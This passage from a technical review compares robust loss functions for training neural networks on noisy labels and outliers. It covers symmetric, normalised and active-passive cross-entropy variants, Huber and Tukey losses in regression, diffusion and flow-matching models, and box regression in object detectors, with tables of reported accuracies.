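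Symmetric cross-entropy, introduced in 2019, adds a second term to cross-entropy in which the label and the prediction swap places. This term contains the logarithm of zero, which the method replaces with a constant, usually −4. The term then equals 4(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the label. This is twice the absolute error, so symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and absolute error. Despite its name, it does not satisfy the symmetry condition. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues gave cross-entropy a weight of 0.1 and the other term a weight of 1. The gradient is then (0.1 + 4p)(1 − p), which is 0.45 at the start of training with 10 classes, half as much as under cross-entropy. For a label that the network contradicts, the gradient never falls below about 0.1, so wrong labels still have at least about a tenth of the effect they have under cross-entropy.

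### Normalised losses and why robustness was not enough

Ma and colleagues showed that one can make any positive loss symmetric by dividing it by its sum over all possible labels. For cross-entropy this gives

normalised cross-entropy = log p / (sum of log pᵢ over all classes),

where p is the probability of the labelled class. The values for all possible labels add up to 1, so the theorem on symmetric noise applies. But when they trained with this loss on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, accuracy was lower than with ordinary cross-entropy. Hu and Ma later measured its accuracy on clean labels as 75.2% on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on CIFAR-100. This is the evidence behind the conclusion of Ma and colleagues that a loss needs more than robustness to train an accurate network.

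They trace the underfitting to the denominator, because the loss can fall when the denominator grows, even if the labelled class's probability stays the same. If this probability is 0.5 and two other classes have 0.25 each, the loss is 0.200. If the others change to 0.4 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.177, although the network has learned nothing about the label. They state that the denominator is largest when the other classes share their probability equally, but in this example it grows when the split becomes unequal. Ou and Zhang describe this effect correctly. They rewrite the gradient as the cross-entropy gradient plus a term that makes predictions less evenly spread, and show that both parts shrink quickly as a sample's fit improves.

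The remedy was to add two symmetric losses. Ma and colleagues call a loss active if it only raises the probability of the labelled class, and passive if it also explicitly lowers the probability of other classes. They count normalised cross-entropy as active and absolute error as passive. Combining one of each worked much better than combining two of the same kind. The table compares one such combination, normalised cross-entropy plus the second term of symmetric cross-entropy, with the earlier losses under symmetric noise.

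| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4% | 60.3% | 19.7% | 70.9% | 41.4% | 7.6% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.4% | 83.3% | 29.1% | 69.0% | 58.9% | 16.2% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 91.3% | 82.1% | 30.7% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 7.6% |
| Active plus passive | 90.8% | 86.0% | 52.7% | 69.0% | 59.5% | 25.8% |

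Generalised cross-entropy and the combined loss each lowered accuracy by about two points on clean CIFAR-100 and raised it by about 18 points at 40% label noise. Symmetric cross-entropy barely lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it did not protect against wrong labels there. The combined loss needed weights of 1 and 1 on CIFAR-10 but 10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, where the passive part learns slowly at first.

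The explanation in terms of active and passive losses is weaker than the results. Ou and Zhang point out that absolute error is passive when written as a sum of differences over all classes, but active when written as 2(1 − p). The two forms are the same function with the same gradient, so the distinction can't explain how a network learns.

### Losses as changing sample weights

Ou and Zhang explain this more precisely. For any loss that depends only on p, the gradient with respect to the scores is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by a number, which acts as the sample's weight. All such losses therefore push a sample's scores in the same direction and differ only in the weight. For cross-entropy the weight is 1 − p, so the worst-fitted samples count most. For absolute error it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero at both ends. Because p changes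 as the network learns, the choice of loss also determines how much each sample counts at each stage of training.

Every loss was scaled so that its largest possible weight was 1, and the average weight was measured over a whole training run with clean labels. On CIFAR-10, the average under absolute error was 11 times smaller than under cross-entropy, and the network still learned well. On CIFAR-100, the average was about 300 times smaller. On this account, combining losses helps because normalised cross-entropy has its highest weights at the start of training and absolute error has them later, so each compensates for the other's low weights.

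If low initial weights cause the underfitting, raising them should fix it. Ou and Zhang tested this by shrinking the log-odds before computing the weight. With 400 classes, a typical sample starts at log-odds of about −6.5, where its weight under absolute error is 0.6% of the maximum. Shrinking the log-odds to −1.6 raises the weight to 56%. In a single run on the 400 classes of WebVision, accuracy rose from 0.25% to 71.9%, slightly above cross-entropy's 70.2%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 71.0% with clean labels and from 1.3% to 60.6% with 40% symmetric noise. These results are strong evidence that low initial weights cause the underfitting, because the change does not alter the direction of each sample's gradient. With more than two classes, however, the modified loss is no longer symmetric, so the symmetry theorem does not explain its good results with noisy labels.

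The same weights help explain robustness. Early in training, the network learns clean samples faster because they are consistent with one another. Under absolute error, this raises their weights, while mislabelled samples, which the network learns more slowly, end up with almost no weight. On CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, clean samples had on average 1.32 times the weight of mislabelled ones under absolute error and 0.53 times under cross-entropy. Compared with training on clean labels, accuracy fell by 10 points under absolute error and 29 points under cross-entropy.

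This protection is temporary because once the network fits the clean samples well, their weights approach zero too, and the mislabelled samples can dominate the gradient. Ou and Zhang trained on MNIST with a constant learning rate and found that networks trained with absolute error eventually overfitted the wrong labels, while those trained with cross-entropy could resist them if the learning rate was raised or lowered enough.

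### The rival explanation from variance

Wang and colleagues also treat the size of a sample's gradient as its weight, but they blame the underfitting on weights that vary too little. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the weights is 0.33 for cross-entropy and 0.09 for absolute error. In their view, informative samples therefore can't stand out enough under absolute error. Their loss, IMAE, replaces the weight with

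exp(T × p(1 − p)),

which is still largest at p = 0.5. With T = 8, the variance is 4.55. On clean CIFAR-100, IMAE reached 69.2%, compared with 8.2% for absolute error and 70.0% for cross-entropy. With 40% symmetric noise it reached 54.7%, and cross-entropy 53.2%. These results come from one fixed random seed, so a difference of 1.5 points is weak evidence.

The paper's results on clean labels contradict the variance explanation. On clean CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set T to 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.002, far below that of absolute error. Yet IMAE fitted the data better than absolute error and reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 89.2%. They also report similar accuracy for all values of T from 0 to 8, including T = 0, where every sample has the same weight and the variance is therefore zero.

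Initial weights explain these results better. The weight in IMAE never falls below 1, whereas absolute error gives a sample with p = 0.01 a weight of 0.04, so IMAE removes the slow start at any T. Variation in the weights does seem to matter once labels are wrong. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, networks trained with T = 8 or T = 16 overfitted much less than those trained with lower values, because these settings give more weight to samples with a middling p than to samples whose labels the network contradicts.

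### Losses proposed in 2026

Most papers after 2020 kept the idea of combining a fast-starting loss with a robust one, and the two most recent families build the fast start into the design. Lemire Paquin and colleagues start from their linear loss, the average score of all K classes minus the labelled class's score. Their α-MAE is

(1 − α) × (linear loss) + αK(1 − p).

With 100 equally likely classes, the linear part, K(1 − p) and cross-entropy all have a gradient of 0.99 with respect to the labelled score. Ignoring the normalisation of the scores, α-MAE therefore starts as fast as cross-entropy for every α. The other proposed loss, SGCE, is the symmetric part of generalised cross-entropy.

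Hu and Ma add two kinds of terms in their losses, BEF and BQF, which differ in the shape of the underlying function. One term sets the labelled class against all the others. The other term compares it with each other class in turn, using its share of the two classes' combined probability. In an untrained network this share is about one half however many classes there are, so the initial gradient does not shrink as classes are added. That fits their finding that the first term alone trained poorly on CIFAR-100 with human labels, while a mixture of the two did well. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100:

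| Study and loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues: cross-entropy | 77.3% | 47.8% | 14.7% | 45.5% |
| SGCE | 74.6% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 41.1% |
| α-MAE | 74.0% | 65.9% | 29.9% | 42.0% |
| Hu and Ma: cross-entropy | 71.4% | 40.0% | 7.8% | 41.8% |
| BEF | 71.9% | 64.6% | 32.8% | 59.2% |
| BQF | 71.5% | 64.6% | 29.8% | 60.3% |

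Both families avoid the collapse of absolute error on clean labels. They score about three points lower than cross-entropy in the first study and no lower in the second. But with the same type of network, cross-entropy scored almost six points higher in the first study, which tuned its weight decay, than in the second. Compared with that better-tuned version, BEF and BQF would also fall behind, by more than five points.

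### Human mistakes and web images

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N pair the original CIFAR images with labels from human annotators, including their real mistakes. About 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100N are wrong, which allows a direct comparison with 40% symmetric noise. In Hu and Ma's experiments, BQF gained 24.6 points over cross-entropy with symmetric noise but only 10.1 with human mistakes, where it reached 59.8% and cross-entropy 49.7%. The gain was smaller because human mistakes harmed cross-entropy less than symmetric noise did, and harmed BQF more. On the worst set of CIFAR-10N labels, also about 40% wrong, BQF reached 81.8% and cross-entropy 61.8%, a gain of 20 points compared with 30 for symmetric noise.

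Lemire Paquin and colleagues report similar accuracies for α-MAE, 59.4% on CIFAR-100N and 81.3% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels. They chose its settings on synthetic noise and did not retune them, so the gains carry over to real mistakes, though they are smaller.

Researchers usually train on the first 50 classes of WebVision and test on clean images of the same classes from another collection, ILSVRC12. Ma and colleagues reached 58.9% accuracy with cross-entropy and 62.6% with their best combined loss. In Hu and Ma's runs, cross-entropy reached 61.4% and BEF 68.6%. Generalised cross-entropy was 5.2 points worse than cross-entropy in Ma and colleagues' study but 4.6 points better in Hu and Ma's.

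On Clothing1M, the choice of training settings made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Hu and Ma report 68.0% for cross-entropy and 70.0% for BEF, the best of their losses. Seven years earlier, Wang and colleagues obtained 71.7% with cross-entropy and 73.2% with their own loss, using the same type of network. Both papers therefore find a gain of one and a half to two points from changing the loss, but their cross-entropy results differ by 3.7 points.

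### Fine-tuning language models

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared training objectives for fine-tuning language models across 8 models and 27 benchmarks. One objective was −p, which is absolute error up to scale and a constant. Where the model was already strong in the subject, −p and similar objectives consistently beat cross-entropy. Absolute error would be expected to fail badly here based on the number of classes alone, because a language model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Cross-entropy won where the model was weak, and no objective was always best in between.

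This pattern fits the explanation based on initial weights. A strong model already gives many correct tokens a high probability, so absolute error has a useful gradient from the first step and gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A weak model is more like an untrained network. Li and colleagues present their findings as being about generalisation, not wrong labels, so the findings are evidence about the drawbacks of absolute error more than about its protection against wrong labels.

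Wrong labels can also severely reduce the accuracy of large language models. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to classify texts. On SST-2, which asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, accuracy fell from 97.0% with clean labels to 86.4% with 20% symmetric noise and 64.6% with 40%. On Trec, a set of questions sorted by type, it fell only from 98.6% to 90.2% at 40% noise.

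Their remedy first detects suspect labels with two small add-on modules, one meant to memorise correct labels and the other wrong ones. GPT-4o then relabels the suspect samples, and a new classifier trains on all the samples, using a robust loss for the relabelled ones. This raised accuracy at 40% noise to 95.8% on SST-2 and 97.6% on Trec. In an ablation on Trec, removing the detector lowered accuracy to 90.2%, while dropping the relabelled samples lowered it to 94.3%. The second test removes both the relabelled samples and their robust loss, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from that of better labels.

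### How training settings change the ranking

Generalised cross-entropy appears in several studies as a baseline, which makes it possible to see how much its measured price depends on the settings. All the results below are for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and the noise is symmetric:

| Study | Cross-entropy, clean | Generalised, clean | Cross-entropy, 40% noise | Generalised, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
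| Ma and colleagues | 70.9% | 69.0% | 41.4% | 58.9% |
| Hu and Ma | 71.4% | 64.6% | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues, gradual decay | 77.3% | 61.4% | 47.8% | 56.4% |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues, one late drop | 75.2% | 66.6% | 50.6% | 64.1% |

The robust losses lower accuracy by 2 to 16 points on clean labels and raise it by 9 to 18 points at 40% noise. The last two rows differ in the learning rate schedule. The rate either declined gradually or stayed constant for the first 95% of training and then dropped. For α-MAE with 40% asymmetric noise, switching from the gradual decline to the late drop raised accuracy from 42.0% to 65.0%. α-MAE was 3.5 points below cross-entropy with the gradual decline and 16 points above it with the late drop.

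Tuning on one kind of noise can also distort results on another. Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose the weight decay and each new loss's parameter at 80% symmetric noise and reused them everywhere else. This treats the losses alike, but settings that suit very noisy labels may be poor for clean ones, so the settings may explain part of the measured drop in accuracy on clean data. Tuning for each task can instead make results too optimistic, because a user rarely knows the type and rate of noise. When Hu and Ma tuned BEF for 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it gained 3.3 points, more than three times its original lead over the closest competing loss.

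These comparisons come from the papers that propose the losses, and the proposed loss usually scores best. Researchers have a natural reason to tune their own method more thoroughly than older ones, and the different scores reported for cross-entropy suggest that baselines are often below their best. A fairer test would give every loss the same amount of tuning and allow early stopping for cross-entropy, with the stopping point chosen using only noisy labels. It would also vary the number of training images. These benchmarks keep that number fixed, so their results can't be used to work out how many extra clean images would make up for a three-point drop in accuracy.

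## Experiments on regression with outliers

In a simulation, researchers know the true function and control the noise, so they can measure both what a robust loss protects against and how much accuracy it loses on clean data. *Robust Nonparametric Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (Shen, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) compares five losses this way. It also proves an error bound for noise with a finite p-th moment, for any p above 1, and the rate of this bound is the same for every Lipschitz loss.

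### Five losses on known functions

Shen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 256 units on 128 or 512 samples, ten times per setting. Four of the target functions have a single input. Blocks is a step function, Bumps has narrow peaks, Heavisine is a sine wave with two jumps, and Doppler oscillates at a changing frequency. A fifth function combines randomly chosen curves of four inputs. The noise was standard normal, heavy-tailed (a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, or Cauchy), or, for the single-input functions, a mixture in which 20% of the values were drawn with a standard deviation of 100.

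No thresholds were tuned. The Huber loss used the classical value k = 1.345 and Tukey's biweight used c = 4.685, which suited the normal noise because its standard deviation was 1. The Cauchy loss was log(1 + r²), whose gradient shrinks once the residual exceeds 1 in absolute value. By the asymptotic variance formula for estimating a single value, it is about 76% as efficient as squared error under this noise.

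The table shows the average squared distance from the true function with 512 samples:

| Function and noise | Squared error | Absolute error | Huber | Cauchy | Tukey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four inputs, normal | 5.10 | 5.82 | 5.17 | 8.73 | 23.3 |
| Blocks, normal | 7.55 | 10.3 | 9.47 | 29.6 | 166 |
| Bumps, normal | 4.25 | 4.38 | 3.81 | 5.61 | 6.50 |
| Heavisine, normal | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.49 | 1.11 | 24,153 |
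| Doppler, normal | 13.2 | 17.5 | 19.2 | 35.6 | 138 |
| Blocks, 20% bad | 103 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 24.6 | 164 |
| Bumps, 20% bad | 143 | 8.07 | 5.83 | 7.25 | 8.34 |
| Heavisine, 20% bad | 100 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 51,982 |
| Doppler, 20% bad | 127 | 20.4 | 14.7 | 53.7 | 137 |

In the rows with normal noise, which represent clean data, Huber loss raised the error on the function of four inputs by 1.5% and absolute error raised it by 14%. When trained with squared error, the network's error fell from 13.7 to 5.1 between 128 and 512 samples. At that rate, Huber loss needs about 2% more data to match squared error, and absolute error needs about 21% more. The classical efficiency losses of 5% for Huber loss and 36% for absolute error correspond to needing 5% and 57% more data.

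Both increases in error on clean data are smaller than the classical ones, but they measure something different. The errors are about five times the noise variance of 1, so most of the error probably comes from having too few samples to learn the function, which affects every loss. The increases were larger on Blocks and Doppler, at 25% and 45% for Huber loss and 37% and 32% for absolute error. Each of these four differences is between 1 and 2.5 standard errors, so the simulation does not give a precise estimate for any one function.

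The benefit of Huber loss is much clearer. With 20% bad samples, networks trained with squared error did 9 to 113 times worse than those trained with Huber loss, whose error barely changed on Blocks and fell on Doppler. The networks had more than 250,000 weights, enough to fit all 512 samples exactly. The choice of loss would hardly have mattered if they had done so, so the large differences suggest that training ended before that point.

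Tukey's biweight failed even on clean data, and quadrupling the number of samples did not help on Blocks. Its gradient is zero for residuals above 4.685, and an untrained network predicts values near zero, so the network learns nothing from targets much larger than 4.685. The functions must have been larger than the printed formulas imply, because the formula for Doppler never exceeds 0.5 in size and predicting zero everywhere would give an error below 0.25. The huge errors on Heavisine come almost entirely from one run in ten, in which the predictions probably moved so far from the targets that every sample's gradient was zero.

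The results for Cauchy noise are less reliable. This noise makes the expected squared error on noisy test targets infinite, and some reported standard deviations are too large for scores that can't be negative. For Heavisine, the paper also reports identical results for 128 and 512 samples.

### Tukey's biweight with a moving scale

The biweight can work if its cut-off scales with the size of the residuals. In *Robust Optimization for Deep Regression*, Belagiannis, Rupprecht and colleagues (2015) divided each residual by a scale based on the median absolute deviation of the training residuals, then applied the biweight with the usual c. For the first 50 training steps they multiplied this scale by 7 so that the large initial residuals would still produce gradients.

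Their networks predicted the positions of body joints in photographs. A limb counts as correct in the stricter version of the usual score if both predicted ends lie within half the limb's length of the true ends. The looser version uses the average distance of the two ends. The share of correct limbs rose on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Scoring | Squared error | Tukey's biweight |
|---|---|---|---|
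| PARSE | strict | 61.1% | 68.5% |
| LSP | strict | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Football | loose | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Volleyball | loose | 78.7% | 81.7% |

This score favors a loss that gives little or no weight to large residuals, because a badly misplaced limb counts the same as one just outside the limit. But the average distance in pixels, which counts large misses in proportion to their size, also fell by 8% to 12%. Belagiannis and colleagues did not add outliers. The large residuals came from unusual poses and imprecise annotations, so the experiment can't separate the protection against outliers from any loss of accuracy on clean data.

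On PARSE, training with the biweight also took only a twentieth of the time to match the lowest error reached with squared error. Part of this speedup may come from larger gradients, which act like a higher learning rate. Joint positions ran from 0 to 1, and dividing a residual by its scale σ multiplies the gradient for small residuals by 1/σ². With σ = 0.05, the gradient is 400 times larger. Belagiannis and colleagues used the same training settings for both losses, and a higher learning rate might have let squared error catch up.

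### A loss that learns its shape

Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, replaced the choice between losses with a continuous parameter α:

ρ(r) = (|α − 2|/α) × [((r/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1].

The scale c sets the residual size at which the loss stops being quadratic. The loss approaches half the squared error as α approaches 2, is a smoothed Huber loss at α = 1, and approaches a form of the Cauchy loss as α approaches 0. With c = 1, the gradient of the loss at a residual of 10 is 10 for α = 2, 0.995 for α = 1, 0.196 for α = 0 and 0.015 for α = −2.

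Training can't choose α by minimising this formula, because lowering α lowers the loss of every sample. Barron therefore turned the loss into a probability distribution and minimised its negative logarithm, which adds a term log(cZ(α)), where Z(α) makes the probabilities add up to one. Going from α = 2 to α = 0 raises this term by 0.57, so it reduces the total loss only if enough residuals are larger than about 1.7c. The distribution does not exist for negative α, so training can't learn the most robust losses in the family.

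Barron tested the loss on estimating depth from single images in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. The network learns by warping one photograph to match another, and the original method minimised the absolute difference between pixels. Barron applied the new loss to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image by its detail at different scales, and gave each coefficient its own α. The scale c stayed at 0.01. The average error below combines seven measures:

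| Training loss | Average error | Squared relative error | Depths within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error on pixels | 0.398 | 2.77 | 72.6% |
| Wavelets, α = 2 | 0.349 | 1.92 | 73.7% |
| Wavelets, α = 1 | 0.356 | 2.14 | 73.8% |
| Wavelets, α = 0 | 0.350 | 2.41 | 76.6% |
| Wavelets, learned α | 0.332 | 2.14 | 76.6% |

The average error falls by 17%, but training with squared error on wavelets already reduces it by 12%. Learning α lowers the error by a further 5%, so most of the gain comes from how the method represents images. The best loss also depends on the measure. Training with squared error gives the best squared relative error, while α = 0 ties for the highest share of predicted depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

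Barron also trained variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, on photographs of faces. With a wavelet representation of the images, a lower bound on the log-likelihood of unseen images rose from 31,505 with normal noise to 36,316 with learned α. A Student's t-distribution with a learned shape reached 36,373. Each model is scored under its own noise distribution, so a more flexible distribution can raise the score directly, and the score is a weaker measure of image quality. Barron added no outliers in either experiment.

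### Diffusion models on contaminated images

A diffusion model learns to generate images by predicting the noise that someone has added to training images, normally with squared error. *RDDPM* (2025) replaces squared error with a Huber loss in diffusion models for finding anomalies in images. Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, used the smoothed version

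k²(√(1 + r²/k²) − 1)

and let k depend on how much noise the image contains. In the main comparison, the threshold falls from 1 for almost clean images to 0.1 for the noisiest. The aim is to preserve fine detail at the end of the generation process and resist outliers at the beginning.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven small sets of 6 to 17 images, each showing one subject or style, and replaced up to 45% of the images with unrelated ones. For each loss, they measured the change in similarity to the correct images relative to clean training. At 45% contamination, the average change over the seven sets was −0.20 for squared error, −0.21 for the smoothed Huber loss with a fixed threshold of 0.1, and −0.10 with the changing threshold. The fixed threshold therefore gave no benefit on average. The changing threshold did better than squared error on five sets and worse on two.

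This measure doesn't show whether a loss performs worse on clean data, because it compares each loss only with itself. A loss whose similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.6 would score worse than one whose similarity fell from 0.5 to 0.45, although its images would still be better. Khrapov and colleagues also chose among several schedules by comparing their results on these same image sets. The scores used the correct images as references, so the choice relied on clean data that someone with a contaminated dataset may not have.

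In a second experiment, they adapted a speech model to 14 new voices, using 16 correct recordings of each voice and 4 from another speaker. When trained with the smoothed Huber loss and a changing threshold, the model produced fewer samples that sounded unlike the intended speaker. The only model they trained on clean recordings used squared error, so this experiment also doesn't show how much the robust loss hurts performance on clean data, if at all.

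Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, used losses that give samples with very large residuals little influence on training. One of them multiplies a sample's gradient by e^(−m/4), where m is its weighted squared residual, so a sample with m = 20 keeps less than 1% of its usual weight. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. With 30% contamination on CIFAR-10, their best loss lowered FID from 93.0 to 77.5 and also beat a Huber loss. Both FID values are very high, partly because Li and Dong deliberately used a small model.

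### A clean control with a full-sized model

Heilmann and Ochs (2026), in *Euclidean Distance-based Flow Matching*, ran a stronger test. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity, x₁ − x₀, that carries a random image x₀ along a straight line to a training image x₁. They replaced the squared distance between prediction and target with the unsquared distance, which has no threshold to tune. They kept all other settings the same and trained each model for 400,000 steps with three random seeds. They then compared the generated images with clean CIFAR-10 using FID, which differs from both training losses.

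| Training images | FID, squared distance | FID, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| 15% replaced by random noise | 29.7 | 19.4 |
| 15% with black or white specks | 9.44 | 6.65 |
| 15% inverted | 6.06 | 5.52 |
| 15% with Gaussian blur | 8.84 | 11.9 |
| 15% with motion blur | 8.48 | 10.4 |

The robust loss did not measurably worsen results on clean data and even improved them slightly. This is surprising because the ideal network trained with squared distance reproduces the distribution of the training images exactly, while one trained with plain distance learns a geometric median of the velocities and has no such guarantee.

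The high number of dimensions helps explain why the robust loss does so little harm on clean data. With independent normal noise, the geometric median is 64% efficient for a single number, 85% for three and more than 99.9% for the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. In high dimensions, clean residuals all have nearly the same length, so giving every sample the same influence changes little. Real errors are correlated between pixels, which reduces the effective number of dimensions, but the classical 36% loss of efficiency clearly does not apply to this kind of loss function.

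Even where the robust loss did better, its protection was incomplete. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026) shows that an error Δ in a training image shifts the target by Δ and the network's input by tΔ, where t runs from 0 to 1 along the path. Near the end of the path, most targets for inputs close to a group of corrupted images are corrupted, so their median is too, even if only 5% of the whole dataset is corrupted.

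Blur reversed the ranking at every tested share from 5% to 15%. Heilmann and Ochs suspect that blurred images lie too close to clean ones for the median to help. Another reason may be that blurred images are easier to predict because they lack fine detail. Under unsquared distance, samples with small residuals influence training as much as the others, so blurred images have more influence than they would under squared distance.

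Kurucu and colleagues keep the squared loss but reduce the weight of samples whose residuals stay large over many training steps. They warn that this can also suppress rare but valid images, while bad images that are easy to predict keep their full weight. The same risks apply to any method that identifies bad samples by their residuals.

### Smooth versions of absolute error in 2026

Noel, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers*, tested two smooth approximations to absolute error, SMAE = r × tanh(r) and SRL = √(r² + ε), on five benchmarks. In one, a straight-line fit where a third of the samples are outliers, the slope was off by 53% with squared error, 23% with Huber loss, 20% with SRL and 5% with SMAE. The other four use neural networks, with 20% to 30% of the training targets corrupted. The table gives the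 root-mean-square test error. Log-cosh, the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, is an older smooth loss.

| Benchmark | Squared error | Huber | Log-cosh | SMAE | SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating digits in images | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| California house prices | 0.209 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Concrete strength | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Wine quality | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.188 | 0.179 | 0.162 |

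Noel and colleagues conclude that their losses are superior on all five benchmarks. For house prices, this holds only for mean absolute error, which is 0.1691 with SRL and 0.1697 with log-cosh. Log-cosh has the lowest root-mean-square error, and SRL does worse on that measure than every loss except squared error.

The comparison with Huber loss is also doubtful, because Noel and colleagues do not report the threshold they used in training. In the three tabular benchmarks, they scaled values to between 0 and 1 and described the corruption as noise of 0.5. At that scale, a Huber loss with k = 0.5, the value in the paper's plot of the losses, is almost the same as squared error. With the plotted settings, the gradient for a residual of 0.5 is 5 times the gradient for a residual of 0.1 under both Huber loss and squared error. The ratio is 4.6 under log-cosh, 4.3 under SMAE and only 1.4 under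 SRL. The benchmarks may therefore mainly show that Huber's threshold was too high.

The networks trained poorly as well. On concrete and wine, their average squared error on the training targets was larger than if they had always predicted the mean target, even when they were trained with squared error. A network can always learn a constant, so these networks were far from the minimum of their loss. Noel and colleagues did not run the benchmarks without corruption, so how much accuracy the robust losses sacrifice on clean data remains unknown.

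### Choosing a threshold from contaminated data

A threshold is usually tuned by training with several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out validation data. If the validation data contain the same kind of outliers as the training data, this can lead to choosing the wrong loss. Suppose the clean values come from N(0,1) and 5% of the values are 10 too high. With plenty of data, squared error gives an estimate of 0.5, and Huber loss with k = 1.345 gives about 0.09. The Huber estimate is much better on clean data. But the mean of the contaminated validation data is also 0.5, so the squared-error estimate has a mean squared error 0.17 lower on those data. Mean absolute error ranks the two correctly, at 1.26 for Huber and 1.33 for squared error.

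A robust measure can have the opposite fault and give too little weight to real mistakes. Shen and colleagues scored every network under all five losses. On Blocks with normal noise and 512 samples, the network trained with the Cauchy loss had the best score under Tukey's biweight, 0.47 compared with 0.60 for the network trained with squared error, but its average squared distance from the true function was four times as large. The biweight gave little weight to the places where the network had missed a step.

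When the errors are symmetric, squared error on contaminated validation data ranks models correctly on average, but the ranking is very noisy. The noise in Shen and colleagues' mixture has a standard deviation of about 45. If two networks' predictions typically differ by 3, the difference between their validation scores on 128 samples has a standard error of about 24, whereas the true difference between absolute error and Huber loss on Blocks was 3.7. With mean absolute error instead, the standard error is at most 0.27 and the true difference was 0.24. That comparison is far more informative, but it would still need several times as many validation samples to be reliable.

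## Huber and absolute-error losses in working systems

Two influential systems from 2015, Fast R-CNN, which finds objects in pictures, and DQN, which learns to play video games, used forms of the Huber loss. Many later systems have done the same. Developers say it protects against bad data and against exploding gradients, which can make training unstable even if every sample is correct. A lower learning rate or gradient clipping can also keep training stable, but neither stops bad samples from shifting the minimum of the loss.

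### Box regression in Fast R-CNN

An object detector draws a box around each object. Fast R-CNN starts from rough boxes, called proposals, that a separate program supplies. For each proposal, a network predicts how far to move the centre horizontally and vertically, as a fraction of the proposal's size, and the logarithms of the factors by which to scale its width and height. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) scales the targets for these corrections to a standard deviation of 1, then trains the network on them with the smooth L1 loss, which is the Huber loss with k = 1.

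Girshick gave two reasons for using the smooth L1 loss in Fast R-CNN. It is less sensitive to outliers than the squared error used in earlier detectors, and squared error can require a carefully tuned learning rate to prevent exploding gradients when the targets are unbounded. He did not test either claim experimentally. Fast R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 66.9% on a standard benchmark, compared with 66.0% for its predecessor R-CNN, but the two systems differ in many ways. Girshick tested several of the changes separately, including joint training and the type of classifier, but not the loss.

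Fast R-CNN's selection of training samples already rules out extreme targets. A proposal contributes to the box loss only if its overlap with a true box is at least half the total area the two cover. Their widths therefore differ by a factor of at most 2, and their centres by at most half the proposal's width. The network's predictions can still be extreme.

The same rule limits how much the loss can reduce the effect of wrong annotations. If an annotator draws a box in the wrong place, the network trains on proposals near that box, and their corrections look ordinary. *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* (2019) illustrates the outlier problem with a poorly placed box rather than a wrong annotation. The box is a hard example that dominates the total loss under squared error. Protecting a detector from such examples means giving less weight to difficult cases, most of which are probably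 correctly annotated.

### Comparisons of detection losses

Later detectors often use a version of smooth L1 with an adjustable threshold β. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) explains that this version is essentially the Huber loss divided by β, so its linear part always has a slope of 1. Lowering β increases the gradient for small residuals without changing it for large ones. A residual of 0.05 has a gradient of 0.05 when β = 1, but 0.5 when β = 0.1, the value given in *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019). Changing β therefore also changes the weight of the box loss relative to the classification loss. *Cascade R-CNN* (2019) notes that the box loss is usually much smaller than the classification loss because most box corrections are minor.

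In *MMDetection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained the same detector with six box losses and several weights for the box loss. Three of the losses (IoU, GIoU and bounded IoU) depend on how much the predicted and true boxes overlap. The table shows average precision on COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs.

| Box loss | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth L1 | 36.4% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
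| Absolute error | 36.8% | 36.9% | 34.0% |
| Balanced L1 | 37.2% | 36.7% | 33.0% |
| IoU | 36.9% | 37.3% | 35.4% |
| GIoU | 37.1% | 37.4% | 35.4% |
| Bounded IoU | 34.0% | 35.7% | 36.8% |

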